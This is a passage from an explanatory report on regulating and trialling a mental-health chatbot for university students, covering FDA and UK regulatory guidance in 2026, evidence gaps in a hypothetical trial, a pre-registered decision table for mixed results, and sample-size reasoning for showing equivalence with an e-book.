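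The committee only advises the FDA, which had not turned these ideas into requirements by late 2026. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds.

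The FDA's discussion paper describes risk in terms of how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. The FDA paper does make clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, so a good safety record for the underlying LLM is not enough. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

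In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to use. Pharmaphorum's *Digital mental health technologies and the changing face of regulation* explains that the MHRA decides whether a product is a device based on its intended purpose and what it does. A chatbot that only educates people might not be regulated, while one that assesses and treats them is likely to need clinical evidence.

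The two bodies are working together on clearer rules for digital mental health products. The second phase of their programme runs from May 2026 to autumn 2028, according to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* page. It includes an "AI airlock", in which companies can try out new ways of evaluating their products with the regulator (MHRA newsletter, 2026). The British Standards Institution (BSI) is also writing a code of practice for clinical studies, *PAS 709:2026 Digital healthcare*, which will cover comparison groups, samples, follow-up, and measures of safety, effectiveness and engagement. The MHRA expects publication in early 2027, so a team planning a trial in December 2026 cannot yet rely on the final text.

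NICE's comments on individual products give some idea of the evidence it looks for. In a consultation on one technology, NICE objected that the evidence did not adequately compare the technology with standard NHS care and included no results beyond three to six months. It asked for data on remission, relapse and quality of life.

| What the FDA's committee or NICE asked for | Does the invented trial provide it? |
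|---|---|
| A comparison stricter than a waiting list (committee) | Yes, the e-book |
| A comparison with standard NHS care (NICE) | No |
| Outcomes beyond symptoms (committee and NICE) | Only if the service adds measures of functioning and quality of life |
| The rate of missed safety events (committee) | Mostly from simulated crises |
| Results beyond six months (NICE) | No, the last contact is a month after the trial |
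| Separate trials for people aged 21 and under (committee) | No, although many students are that young |

The committee thought people aged 21 and under needed their own large trials and designs suited to their age. This would be awkward for a university, which has students both under and over 21. The service may not need a regulator's approval to offer an existing product, but it should at least publish the number of students aged 21 and under and check their results for harm.

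### When the results conflict

The service should agree on its response to mixed results before it sees any, and put the following table in its registration.

| Result | Possible explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alliance, no extra fall in anxiety, narrow confidence interval | Students like the chatbot, but it adds little to the exercises | Do not offer it as a better treatment for anxiety than the e-book |
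| Strong alliance, no clear difference in anxiety, wide confidence interval | The trial was too small | Claim neither a benefit nor equality, and recruit more students |
| Larger fall in anxiety, low liking | The exercises work but are unpleasant, or the chatbot is irritating | Offer it as a choice, and fix the irritations without removing the exercises |
| Larger average fall in anxiety, but more students get reliably worse | It helps some students and harms others | Hold back until clinicians have reviewed every case |
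| Larger fall in anxiety, but students attend fewer seminars | They may feel calmer because they are avoiding what they fear | Do not count the fall as a success until interviews explain it |
| Good results, but the chatbot mishandles a simulated crisis | The trial had too few crises to reveal the fault | Withdraw it until the developer fixes the fault and it passes again |

A dangerous fault outweighs everything else in the table. After safety, symptoms and functioning should count for more than ratings of alliance or liking, because the service is offering the chatbot as help for anxiety. These ratings can still help explain why a result occurred.

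Whether students like the chatbot matters more outside a trial, where nobody reminds them to use it. If most students abandon an effective but irritating chatbot within a week, few will benefit. The service should therefore monitor how many students keep using the chatbot after the trial.

If two treatments work equally well, a service can reasonably choose the one students like more, but equality is hard to prove. Suppose the service considers a difference of less than 1 point on the GAD-7 too small to matter. With 175 students per group at the end, the confidence interval extends 1.05 points either way, so even an observed difference of zero would not quite rule out a 1-point difference. The service would need about 525 students per group for an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot and the e-book were equal to within 1 point. Because the trial has no untreated group, the service would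 also need evidence from elsewhere that the e-book works, since two useless treatments can produce equal results.
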